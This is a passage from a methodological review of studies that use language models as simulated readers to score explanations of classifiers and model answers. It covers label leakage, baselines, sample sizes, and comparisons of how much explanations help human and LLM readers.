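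Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mainly solve the classification task themselves, but stress that their results don't show that simulators don't use the explanations. The explanations may have contained little information that the simulators didn't already have. Explanations can also correct some predictions and spoil others, which leaves the score nearly unchanged. Predictions under different prompts agreed 77% to 90% of the time, so at least 10% differed. If explanations corrected 6% of the predictions and spoiled 4%, the score would rise by only two points.

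A team could test this more directly by swapping the explanations of two classes. If the prompt describes dentists with the concepts for teachers and the simulator's predictions stay the same, the simulator probably isn't using the explanations.

### Hidden names and label leakage

ConSim also included prompts that replaced the class names with codes such as Class_0. A simulator that receives only the codes has to guess, so explanations have much more room to help. GPT-4o-mini did clearly better with explanations in these tests, which also produced most of the visible differences between methods.

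But the simulator now has to work out both which profession each code stands for and how the classifier recognises that profession. An explanation can raise the score by revealing only the first. Poché and colleagues measured this with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which explains each class by its own name. Its explanation of Class_0 might be "surgeon", which gives no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

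When the prompt showed the class names, this baseline scored within 0.2 points of using no explanation. When the names were hidden, it beat every concept method, scoring 2.2 points higher than SAE, the best of them, and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. SAE's gain over no explanation was therefore about 11.6 points, less than the gain from the names alone. These scores can't show whether SAE's explanations gave the simulator any information about the classifier beyond the meaning of the codes.

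Removing class names from the explanations would not prevent this label leakage, because *dental* and *teeth* identify the class just as well. Human surveys that hide class names have the same weakness, as the recipe keywords showed. One remedy is to give a control group the bare class names as explanations.

### Recommendations and limits

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the classifier's errors in the test to make the shortcut easier to detect. They also recommend adding a label-leakage baseline and using tasks that are new or too hard to solve from general knowledge.

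Researchers should use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report each one's results separately. They should also repeat the test with enough different samples of texts. The 2026 study used 50 samples per set of classes. With so many answers, even a one-point gain can be statistically significant, so researchers should report the size of the differences as well as their significance.

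The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and answered without reasoning step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task without them. All the datasets were public, and the team assumed that the simulators' training data included these tasks or enough knowledge to solve them. The results therefore may not apply to a private dataset on an unfamiliar subject.

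### Familiarity that nobody can remove

A simulator's prior knowledge distorts scores much as a person's does. On the IMDB reviews, simulators gave the true sentiment more than 90% of the time from class names alone. Correcting 90% for guesses between two labels gives a k of 0.8, which by the k formula would shrink a 10-point difference between two explanation methods to 2 points.

A team testing explanations on people can recruit readers who haven't seen the dataset. It can't change what an existing language model was trained on, and the developer often doesn't publish what the training data contained. Switching to another model may not help much, since many are trained on similar collections of web text. Qwen, Gemma and Phi agreed on about 85% of their predictions. A team can better approximate a reader who is new to the data by writing new texts that no model has trained on and planting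 a rule in them, as in a survey with people.

Unlike returning participants, a simulator retains nothing from earlier prompts if each prompt starts a new conversation. The order of the methods therefore doesn't matter, and comparing answers with and without explanations avoids the practice effects that complicate before-and-after tests with people. But repeating the test 50 times with one simulator only makes the estimate for that simulator more precise. It doesn't show whether another reader, human or not, would answer the same way.

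### People and language models on the same task

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested explanations of single answers, rather than class explanations, with both human and language model readers. A language model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether all birds fly, and explained its answer. The reader then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, such as whether some birds fly, first without the explanation and then with it.

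The 28 human participants, all students, predicted GPT-4's answers. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1 did the same task on a larger set of questions, with explanations from three models.

| Reader | Average gain from explanations | If unable to tell |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 points (61.4% to 63.4%) | Had to guess |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30 to 32 points | Could decline, which counted as wrong |
| GPT-4.1 | 15 to 16 points | Could decline, which counted as wrong |

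Explanations helped all three on average, but by very different amounts. The gain for people could easily be due to chance, because with about 700 answers per round, the difference has a margin of error of at least 5 points if the answers are independent. Participants still became much more confident, and their average confidence rating rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

The language models' gains are inflated because declining to answer counted as an error. In one condition, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 57% of the questions without explanations and 91% with them. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%, but its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%. If it had guessed instead of declining and got half of those guesses right, the overall scores would have been 69% and 85%, and the gain would have been 16 points instead of 33. The published figures also contain errors.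 In another condition, overall accuracy without explanations is 35.8%, which is higher than the 33.2% of questions that GPT-3.5-turbo reportedly answered.

The language model's individual predictions also agreed poorly with people's. On the questions people answered, the model gave the same answer as a person 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Two readers choosing yes or no at random would agree 50% of the time. A person who is right 61% of the time and a model that is right 80% of the time would agree on 57% of the questions if their mistakes were unrelated.

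Explanations may also help people and language models on different types of questions. They helped people most on follow-up questions to which Hong and Roth had added relevant facts, with a gain of 6 points. For GPT-3.5-turbo, explanations of GPT-4's answers helped least on these questions. This evidence is weak because people answered only 100 questions of each type per round. Overall, the study doesn't support substituting either language model for people, even though explanations raised both models' average scores.

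### Explanations that fit another model

In their next study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini instead of human readers to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning written by the model under test raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points. Naming the sentence that most influenced the model's answer raised it by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most important word or phrase added almost nothing.

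GPT-5-mini was then given one model's reasoning and asked to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama-3-8B raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information useful for predicting any model's answers about the same passage. In one published example, GPT-5-mini had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning it received stated that the passage mentions no such office, which nearly gives away the answer.

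The same control would work for class explanations, whether the readers are people or simulators. A team could train a second classifier on the same classes but different data, then show some readers its keyword lists while they predict the first classifier's labels. If these lists help as much as the first classifier's own, readers are learning about the classes or about behavior that both classifiers share.

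### Checking a simulator against people

Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. Those in industry said they almost always defaulted to automated judges to evaluate generated text. One professor described checking such judges against human annotations of a small subset.

In a label survey, a simulator can have the same average accuracy as people and still rank the explanation methods differently, so the check should focus on differences between methods. If a simulator has ranked ten methods, the team could test the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked ones on people. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 10-point difference would take 36 newcomers per method. If people do no better with the highest-ranked method than with the lowest-ranked one, the team has little reason to trust the ranking of the other eight.
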